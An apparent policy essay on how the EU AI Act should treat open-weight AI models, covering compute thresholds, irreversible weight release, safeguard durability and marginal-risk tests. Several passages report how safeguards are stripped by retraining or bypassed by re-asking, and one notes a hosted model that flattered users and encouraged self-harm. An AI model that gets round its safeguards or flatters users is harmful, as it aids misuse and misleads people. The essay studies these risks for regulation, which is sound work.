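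Some scientific models also face uncertainty about their classification. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, as a systemic-risk model. ESM3 would first have to qualify as a general-purpose model, but the Commission's indicative test covers models that generate language, images or video.

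### When does fine-tuning make a university a provider?

Most academic groups adapt existing models, and the one-third rule protects nearly all of them. Suppose a university fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on two billion tokens of medical text. The original took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the university would become a provider only if it used more than 1.3 × 10^25. It actually uses

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP

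which is about 1/2,600 of the limit. To exceed the limit, it would have to train on more than five trillion tokens, at a cost of about $30 million.

The rule is much stricter when the university doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it. The limit then falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. For a 70-billion-parameter model without systemic-risk status, that limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP allows training on only about 80 billion tokens. Adapting a model to a new language can easily take more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a version of Llama 70B for South-East Asian languages that was trained on another 200 billion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That would exceed the fallback limit, even though it is far less than a third of the compute Meta used for the original.

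The Commission's own translators may have to work this out, since in July 2026 they released a model for EU institutions that builds on Mistral's Mixtral, according to Slator. Compute estimates can also vary a lot even when developers know their hardware. *Thomson* (2026) gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for a model made by further training, which is 2.2 times the estimate you get by assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

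Researchers who build on open models therefore have their own reason to want developers to publish their training compute. The relief exempts developers from recording it.

### Could a public team carry out the safety duties?

Developers can fairly say that comparing today's models with the 10^25 FLOP threshold proves little about the future, because the threshold is fixed and public projects are growing. The European Commission launched a competition for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. According to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the winner will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. If the model used all 400 billion parameters for each token, it would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts design that used a tenth of the parameters for each token could train on ten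 times as many tokens before crossing it.

Developers also say that a small team can't test for systemic risks. It may have no specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Commission admits that the market for outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent.

Apertus is the best evidence on the other side. Although the model is below the threshold, its team tested every release candidate for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms, and a bad result could block the release. Anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so the team also tested versions with the refusals removed and gave outside evaluators access to them.

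Article 55 would require more than tests before release. The Apertus team also keeps its detailed test criteria private to avoid helping malicious users, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the testing was. The team isn't small, with 23 core members and dozens of contributors, but a small group is unlikely to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

Employing five evaluators for a year at an assumed salary of €100,000 each would cost €500,000, around 2 or 3% of the cost of chip time for a 10^25 run. Real testing might cost several times as much, but that would still be a modest share of the project's cost.

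The weak point in this reply is that public teams often receive computing time rather than money, and a university can't pay a biologist with computing time. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* describes the prize for the 400-billion-parameter competition as up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, and requires full compliance with the AI Act. A funder that can award that much computing time can add a budget for testing. That would solve the problem better than an exemption, because public funding doesn't make a dangerous model any safer for the people at risk from it.

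### Relief by type of developer

Lawmakers could instead base relief on who the developer is. Wernick and Meding want research organisations that must comply to get the same privileges as small companies and start-ups. The privileges they cite mainly concern high-risk systems and supervised testing schemes, so lawmakers would need to write new ones for general-purpose models. The Commission already promises to give particular consideration to developers who had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025, which helps newcomers of any kind.

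This approach would direct help to the groups that need it, but the line between research institutions and companies is blurred. OpenEuroLLM includes both. The EUROPA consortium won a public competition, but the rules required a private-sector leader, so an Italian company, Domyn, leads it. The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, so partners could gain relief by putting a university in charge. Wernick and Meding themselves warn against letting companies use accommodations for academics to escape their duties.

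A developer's size is no better as a guide to danger, since a company with 40 employees and wealthy investors can train a very capable model. Relief by developer type is therefore reasonable for documentation duties, where misclassifying a developer would do the public little harm, but safety duties should depend on the model. A short standard form for the copyright policy and training summary, open to non-commercial research groups and very small companies, would address the burden they face for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

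## Does it matter that released weights cannot be recalled?

Neither a university nor a company can take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them. Safety advocates therefore want open-weight models to be subject to at least the same safety duties as hosted models, which run on a company's own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical grounds for this view. Its co-authors include Hugging Face staff, so the view isn't held only by people who dislike open models.

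### What a developer gives up on release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues reported that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can close its own download page, which slows a model's spread but leaves existing copies in use, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

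A developer that releases weights also loses the ability to monitor its users. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts they come from, but it can do neither when people run the model on their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as "lost permanently" on release.

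People who have the weights can usually remove a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already exist in versions with their safeguards deliberately removed, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model for a harmless task.

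Finally, a developer can't repair every copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can correct a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas a corrected open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Someone who wants the dangerous ability has no reason to install the corrected version. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, so a leading open developer accepts this part of the argument.

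Because released weights cannot be recalled, the developer of an open-weight model has to find some problems before release that the developer of a hosted model could correct afterwards. A developer that is unsure can host the model first and publish the weights later. None of this matters much for a model with no dangerous abilities.

### One month against two years

Suppose a model can help people commit a serious crime, and its developer hasn't noticed. At any given time, 100 people would use it for that crime if they could. Researchers discover the ability one month after release. All the numbers here are invented.

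If the model is hosted, the company corrects it on the day of the discovery:

100 people × 1 month = 100 person-months of exposure

If the weights are public, downloaded copies stay in use for two years:

100 people × 24 months = 2,400 person-months of exposure

The exposure is 24 times as large, and 2,300 of the 2,400 person-months come after the discovery.

Suppose the developer could run a test before release that has a 50% chance of finding the ability, and that it would fix or withhold the model if the test found it. On average, the test would prevent 50 person-months of exposure for the hosted model and 1,200 for the open one, or 24 times as much exposure for the same price.

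The result depends heavily on how quickly the host acts. A host that takes six months to notice and correct the problem allows 600 person-months of exposure, so the open model's exposure is only four times as large. The example also assumes that nobody else releases a comparable model in those two years. Many of the 100 people might lack the money, materials or skill to carry out the crime, so exposure isn't the same as harm.

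### Can safeguards last?

Irreversible release would be less worrying if safeguards could not be trained out of the weights. So far, those that developers add after the main training have not lasted well. Researchers who propose a new defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test these defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps.

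Filtering the training data has worked better, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without text on dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons). Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about harmless topics that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons, but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards withstood.

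That is a real improvement, but 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the tokens used in the models' original training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on this scale might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need to find suitable data would hold attackers back. Filtered models can also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

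Newer methods intervene during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also suppressed the unwanted knowledge while the model was learning. In a test on medical text with a model of one billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained models that store subjects such as virology and cybersecurity in separate modules. A developer could delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users. In models of up to five billion parameters, this removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. However, Roland and colleagues tested it against attackers with limited data, and expect more determined ones to recover part of what was removed.

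These models are much smaller than the leading open ones. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, has nearly 100 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. Filtering also seems to work better for some dangers than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

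Safeguards are also hard to evaluate. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in which each research group chooses its own attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, ranks strict filtering as the most durable safeguard so far but still calls protecting open weights an unsolved problem. For now, a regulator shouldn't accept a model's safeguards as a reason to skip testing what the model can do without them.

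### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) argues that checking how often a model refuses harmful requests reveals little about an open release, since attackers can alter the model. OpenAI's researchers therefore made harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b and measured their capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

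OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss models with o3, a hosted model it had rated below "High" capability. A model rated "High" gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, or a comparable advantage in cyberattacks. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. The two were about level on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never beat o3, and without hints it failed every simulated attack on a network. The altered gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

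The study also provides evidence on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, but this made no noticeable difference when Wallace and colleagues compared it with a similar model trained on the full amount. A likely reason O'Brien and colleagues got a better result is that they removed the documents they flagged, whereas OpenAI left about half of this material in.

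OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small and their software tools simple. Most of their tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. They warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

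The result also applies to only one model in August 2025. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of 32. The two studies used different simulated networks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but an open model that gets a third of the way through a long attack on its own needs a new assessment. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again a few times.

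### Hosted models fail too

Defenders of open weights reply that control over a hosted model is less reliable than the argument implies. In the July industry letter published by Microsoft, they pointed out that attackers can breach and misuse closed models too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models were the intruders and open weights were not involved.

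Theft is the strongest version of this reply, since nobody can recall stolen weights either. Suppose there is a 5% chance that thieves copy the hosted model in the example and spread it as widely as an open one. Its expected exposure is then

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 2,400 = 215 person-months

The open model's exposure is still 11 times as large. The risk of theft is a good reason for the Act's cybersecurity duty, but that duty can do little for a model whose weights are already public. More of the protection has to come from evaluating the model before release.

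Permanence also makes a model safer to build on, because nobody can withdraw it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the US government effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 over security concerns. According to The Next Web, Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't practically apply a rule about users' nationality to a shared cloud service. A hospital that runs a downloaded model doesn't risk losing it this way. However, permanence also makes a model more dangerous if it turns out to be harmful.

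The letter's signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If defenders used the open model in the example to find and fix the underlying weakness within three months, the exposure would fall from 2,400 person-months to 300. A fix that quick is plausible for a software flaw but much less so for a virus.

But defenders don't always need public weights. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, so they could prepare their defences before the public had access. The drawback is that someone has to choose the group. When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's security team during the attack, the team needed a model it could run without anyone's permission.

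### Opening a model in stages

Developers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by starting with a hosted model and publishing the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access through Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

In the invented example, researchers found the dangerous ability after one month. With a two-month hosted stage, they would have found it before anyone could download the model, and the exposure would have been at most 100 person-months. But this works only if people look for the ability during the hosted stage. Criminals may avoid a service that monitors them, and some dangers appear only when users modify the model. Developers can reduce this second problem by letting customers modify the model on the developer's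 own servers, where the developer can still cut off access.

Tse and colleagues recommend fully releasing a model only if its risk would remain broadly acceptable even after malicious modification. They recommend staged or restricted access for riskier models, and suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line", such as giving serious help with a biological attack. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes similar tiers, because one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

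### Anthropic and Thinking Machines

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's view in *Our position on open-weights models* on 27 July 2026. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, and Anthropic considers whether the weights are open irrelevant to that danger. The company's second concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. It thinks open weights may pose a higher risk of such misuse because they are hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them.

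Amodei nevertheless opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. Anthropic wants sufficiently capable models to undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It wants the results to settle whether open models are riskier, and cites the research on separate modules as a possible way to make open models safer. It adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's cooperation.

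Four days later Thinking Machines, an open-weight developer, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which addresses the same problem but is not a direct reply to Anthropic. The paper accepts that release is irreversible and that refusals are not a durable safeguard. Before its recent release of two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and tested versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

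Thinking Machines and Anthropic agree on most of the facts, and both favour testing before release, but they differ on who should decide. Thinking Machines plans to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, but it hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify the next stage or make it stop. Anthropic wants a legal requirement, although it doesn't define "sufficiently capable" either.

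The fact that released weights cannot be recalled strengthens the case for requiring tests by law before release. Thinking Machines may be very careful, but a voluntary policy does nothing about a developer that skips the tests, and a single careless release is enough to make a dangerous model permanently available. A legal duty would cover developers that want to sell or publish in the EU, though not every developer in the world.

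### Missing paperwork can be supplied later

The AI Act already imposes such a duty on systemic-risk models, and irreversibility is a strong reason not to exempt open ones. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but for open weights that would only stop further official downloads. Incident reports are also less useful when the provider can't see what users do. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

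Regulators could go further and make the safety duties stricter for open weights. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. That is sensible if regulators measure capability directly. But it is a poor reason to lower the compute threshold for open models, because a lower threshold would cover projects such as Apertus without any evidence that they are dangerous.

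The licence makes no difference to whether released weights can be recalled, so safety duties should depend on whether people can download a model and what it can do.

Irreversibility matters much less for the documentation relief. If the AI Office finds in 2028 that it needs the energy figures for a small open model, the developer can still supply them, provided it kept records. The delay is inconvenient, but it doesn't expose anyone to a dangerous model.

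Records of data filtering are the main exception. Filtering is the most durable safeguard available, but outsiders can't tell from the weights whether a developer used it, and Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data developers removed. The file that open developers are excused from writing would include this information. Requiring them to describe their filtering on the model card would make it public and keep the rest of the relief.

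## Could relief turn on the risk a release adds?

The fact that nobody can recall a model's weights matters less if people could already do everything the model helps them do. A model that recites the symptoms of anthrax adds almost nothing to a world that has Wikipedia, however permanent its release. A marginal-risk test would grant or refuse relief according to this difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

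Risk here means the harm expected over some period, counting both its likelihood and its severity. Marginal risk is measured against the tools and information people would have without the release. Suppose a country expects 1,000 serious online frauds next year without a certain model and 1,030 with it. The model's marginal risk is 30 frauds. The developer should not be blamed for all 1,030, even if every fraudster switched to the new model.

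Marginal risk has little to do with the documentation duties. Officials can still lack information about the energy use of a model that adds no danger. A ten-person company would also spend far more proving that its release adds little risk than writing the technical file. A marginal-risk test is worth considering only for the safety duties, where it is closer to the purpose of the rules than a test based on licensing or compute.

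### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. The 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub as well as academics. They ask an analyst to take one kind of misuse at a time and work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
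2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The steps on defence can change the answer a good deal. A filter that catches phishing emails works whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes fluent phishing emails may add less risk than its output suggests. Assessing one misuse at a time also separates threats that people tend to lump together. Finding flaws in software and writing malware are both "cyber risks", but the defences against them differ.

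Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to assess seven earlier studies of dangers ranging from cloned voices to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six had not, on their own, shown that open models increased the risk, but added that this didn't make the studies wrong. An incomplete study also doesn't show that the risk stayed the same.

The framework can count against open models. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues already judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop. They also admitted that the framework leaves out the benefits of a release, so it can't settle whether to publish, and that it can't cover unforeseen dangers.

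Since then, other researchers have made some of the missing measurements. Government institutes now estimate how long open models lag behind closed ones, OpenAI has tested a version of its own open model that it deliberately modified to be harmful, and biologists have run a trial with people in a real laboratory.

### Software flaws in 2024 and 2026

Kapoor and colleagues examined the automated search for software flaws as one of their cases. Anyone from a lone hacker to a government might attempt it. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one, while defenders have to worry about all of them. But companies layer their defences so that a single flaw isn't enough, and they pay people who report flaws.

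Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find security flaws. Closed models didn't look much safer, because most people who ask a model to look for flaws have good reasons, and the host can't easily identify those who don't. Defenders could use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep their lead in tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

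That last assumption has become harder to defend. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code some time before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave such fixes to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model used each fix to identify the flaw and build an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacker could read files and steal saved passwords as soon as a victim loaded a web page.

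Defenders have also gained. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trusted organisations with early access to Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla could also close this particular gap by shipping its fixes sooner. Still, a new analysis could hardly justify calling the marginal risk low without much better evidence about defence. The 2024 conclusion may have been right for the models available at the time, but it would have been a poor basis for an exemption with no end date.

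The Firefox experiment shows what GLM-5.3 can do, but it doesn't complete the new analysis. Step four requires assessing what GLM-5.3 adds, which depends on what attackers already had.

### Added to what?

Compared with a search engine, GLM-5.3 adds a great deal, because a search engine doesn't write exploits.

GLM-5.3 adds less to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download, such as Kimi K3, but it apparently still adds some. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model built no exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice in any of 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models built one in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 seems more capable than Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries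 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

If the baseline includes closed models, GLM-5.3 adds no new capability, since Mythos Preview could build such exploits five months before Fasano and colleagues wrote. But strangers could not simply log in and use Mythos Preview to attack a browser. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison. Even so, anyone setting a baseline that includes closed models has to specify whether it covers everything those models can do or only what an attacker can get them to do.

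The table shows how much the choice can matter. It uses invented figures for the yearly harm from one type of attack.

| Baseline | Harm at the baseline | Harm with the release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and older tools | 100 | 140 | 40% |
| The same, plus existing open models | 130 | 147 | 13% |
| The same, plus closed models | 145 | 150 | 3% |

The release adds less under each successive baseline because more of the attackers already have something nearly as good. If the rule gave relief to releases that add less than 10%, the developer would qualify only under the last baseline.

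Taken literally, the definition points to a baseline that includes closed models, since they are among the tools people have. Counting only web search in 2026 would blame one developer for harm that others had already made possible. However, a company can tighten a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the model. That lowers the baseline, but copies of the open model remain available. In the table, better safeguards on closed models might bring the baseline back towards 130 a year later, and the release would then have added far more than 3%. A fair baseline would therefore count closed models only to the extent that attackers can actually use them, and only for as long as that access is likely to last.

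Existing open models are a sounder reference point because nobody can withdraw them. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, makes the strongest form of this argument. It agrees with the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it is too late to restrict powerful offensive cyber abilities to well-meaning users. That is a good reason not to worry much about the next model with the same abilities as GLM-5.3, but it does not justify relaxing about a model that goes well beyond them.

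Developers can also stretch the baseline to include models they expect others to release. Suppose a laboratory expects a rival to publish an equally capable model in three months. In the earlier example of 100 would-be criminals, the laboratory would then add only 300 person-months of exposure by releasing its own model now, rather than 2,400. But the rival can reason the same way, and if both therefore publish early, exposure starts sooner than if both had waited.

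### The gap in months

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the open model on a general index of ability to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the leading open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

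In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. In July, the UK AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again over the summer.

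How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A regulator that relied on public tests might therefore overestimate how much risk an open release adds.

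The number of months by which open models trail closed ones is also a poor measure of harm. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. But Mythos Preview had appeared in between, and it scored 57% on a test of exploit building, against 21% for GLM-5.2. A four-month gap can matter much more just after a jump in capability than when progress is slow. The UK institute sensibly treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, though they still have to use that time.

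The moving baseline makes it harder for developers to plan. A laboratory that starts training in January can't know what its rivals will have published by June, so it can't know whether its own model will count as adding much risk. It also has a reason to let a rival release first, since its own model would then add less. A compute threshold has plenty of faults, but it avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what competitors release.

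### Ten small steps

Suppose that ten open models come out one after another, and that each raises the total risk by 5% over the level the last one left behind. Starting from 100, the total becomes

100 × 1.05^10 ≈ 163

Total risk has risen by 63%, yet each of the ten developers could truthfully show that its model added only 5% and pass a test with a limit of 10%. If each release added 9.9%, all ten would still pass, and total risk would rise by 157%.

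Open-weight releases between mid-June and the start of December 2026 included GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. At that pace, ten leading models would arrive in about a year, though nobody has shown that each of these releases raised the risk by 5%. OpenAI's researchers warned about this kind of gradual increase in risk when they tested gpt-oss.

The calculation leaves out improvements in defence. If defenders cut the risk by 4% between one release and the next, each round raises the total by only 0.8%, and after ten rounds it is about 108. Small increases add up to a serious risk only when defences fail to keep pace, and assessing each release separately would not show whether they had.

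One remedy is to fix the baseline: the Commission could publish a list of the tools and models that count as already available and keep it unchanged for, say, two years. Another is an absolute ceiling on the risk a release may pose, regardless of what is already available. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that developers set such thresholds. They cite US government guidance that work on a system should stop safely while it presents uncontrolled catastrophic risks.

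| Release | Total risk | Within 10% of the previous level? | Within 10% of the starting level? | Below a ceiling of 130? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 110 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5th | 128 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6th | 134 | Yes | No | No |
| 10th | 163 | Yes | No | No |

A fixed baseline of 100 with a 10% limit is equivalent to a ceiling of 110, but the two remedies differ in how the number is chosen. A fixed baseline treats the risk on some past date as acceptable, which it may not have been. Setting a ceiling directly requires someone to say openly how much harm is tolerable, which governments tend to avoid.

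Both remedies are hard on latecomers. The developer of the seventh model can fairly object that the risk was already above the ceiling, and that holding its model back would barely lower it. This objection would be strong against a ban, but it is weaker here because a developer that fails the test only has to carry out the safety duties. If its model adds nothing, the evaluation should confirm that, and the developer can publish.

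No single laboratory can calculate the total risk to society, so a workable ceiling would have to apply to the model itself. A model might exceed the ceiling, for instance, if a novice could use it to complete the main steps of making a dangerous virus. Tse and colleagues recommend red lines of this kind.

### What can an experiment measure?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment quite close to that example in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks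 that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received training only in safety and how to use a language model, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had made them.

The main result was that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and the group got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

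This trial directly measured marginal risk against a web-search baseline, and its result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But it is much less conclusive than a sample of 153 people would suggest. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. The trial used closed models rather than open ones, and models have improved a lot since. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

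The trial also shows why a legal limit of 10% would be hard to apply. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a 10% increase would bring that to about 7.3%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need roughly 23,000 people in each group, by the standard formula. No developer will do that before a release. Human trials can rule out very large effects, but not the small increases that matter for the accumulation problem.

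Tests of the model alone are much quicker. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers, and published its assessment about three weeks after the release. For the exploit test, CAISI gave the model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, along with the fix for each, and scored how powerful an attack the model could build. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5, both closed models. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed models.

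These figures compare the models' abilities, not the risk to the public. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. It left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. Both choices make the open release appear to add less risk than it does. The refusals probably didn't affect the exploit-building results, since GLM-5.2 refused none of ten such tasks in a separate CAISI test.

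Even GLM-5.2's refusals depend on who is asking and how. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that it refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set.

### Does the Act leave room?

The Act compares models with each other rather than comparing the risk with and without a release. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, which may be open or closed.

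The definition of high-impact capabilities can give the opposite answer to a marginal-risk test. An open model that equals the best closed models on the day it is released meets the definition, even if closed models are already so easy to misuse that the release adds no risk. An open model that is half a year behind the leaders but far ahead of anything else people can download might add a great deal of risk and still not meet the definition. The Commission could try to cover the second model through its power to designate models with an equivalent impact.

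A provider above the compute threshold could use this idea to contest the presumption, arguing that equally capable open models already exist and that its own therefore poses no systemic risk. The text does not clearly rule this out. But under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's mitigations are not grounds for removing a model from the class. For open weights, this is plainly right when the mitigation is training the model to refuse harmful requests, because anyone can train that behaviour away. It is harsher on a developer that kept dangerous biology out of the training data, though the developer could present the result as a missing ability rather than a mitigation.

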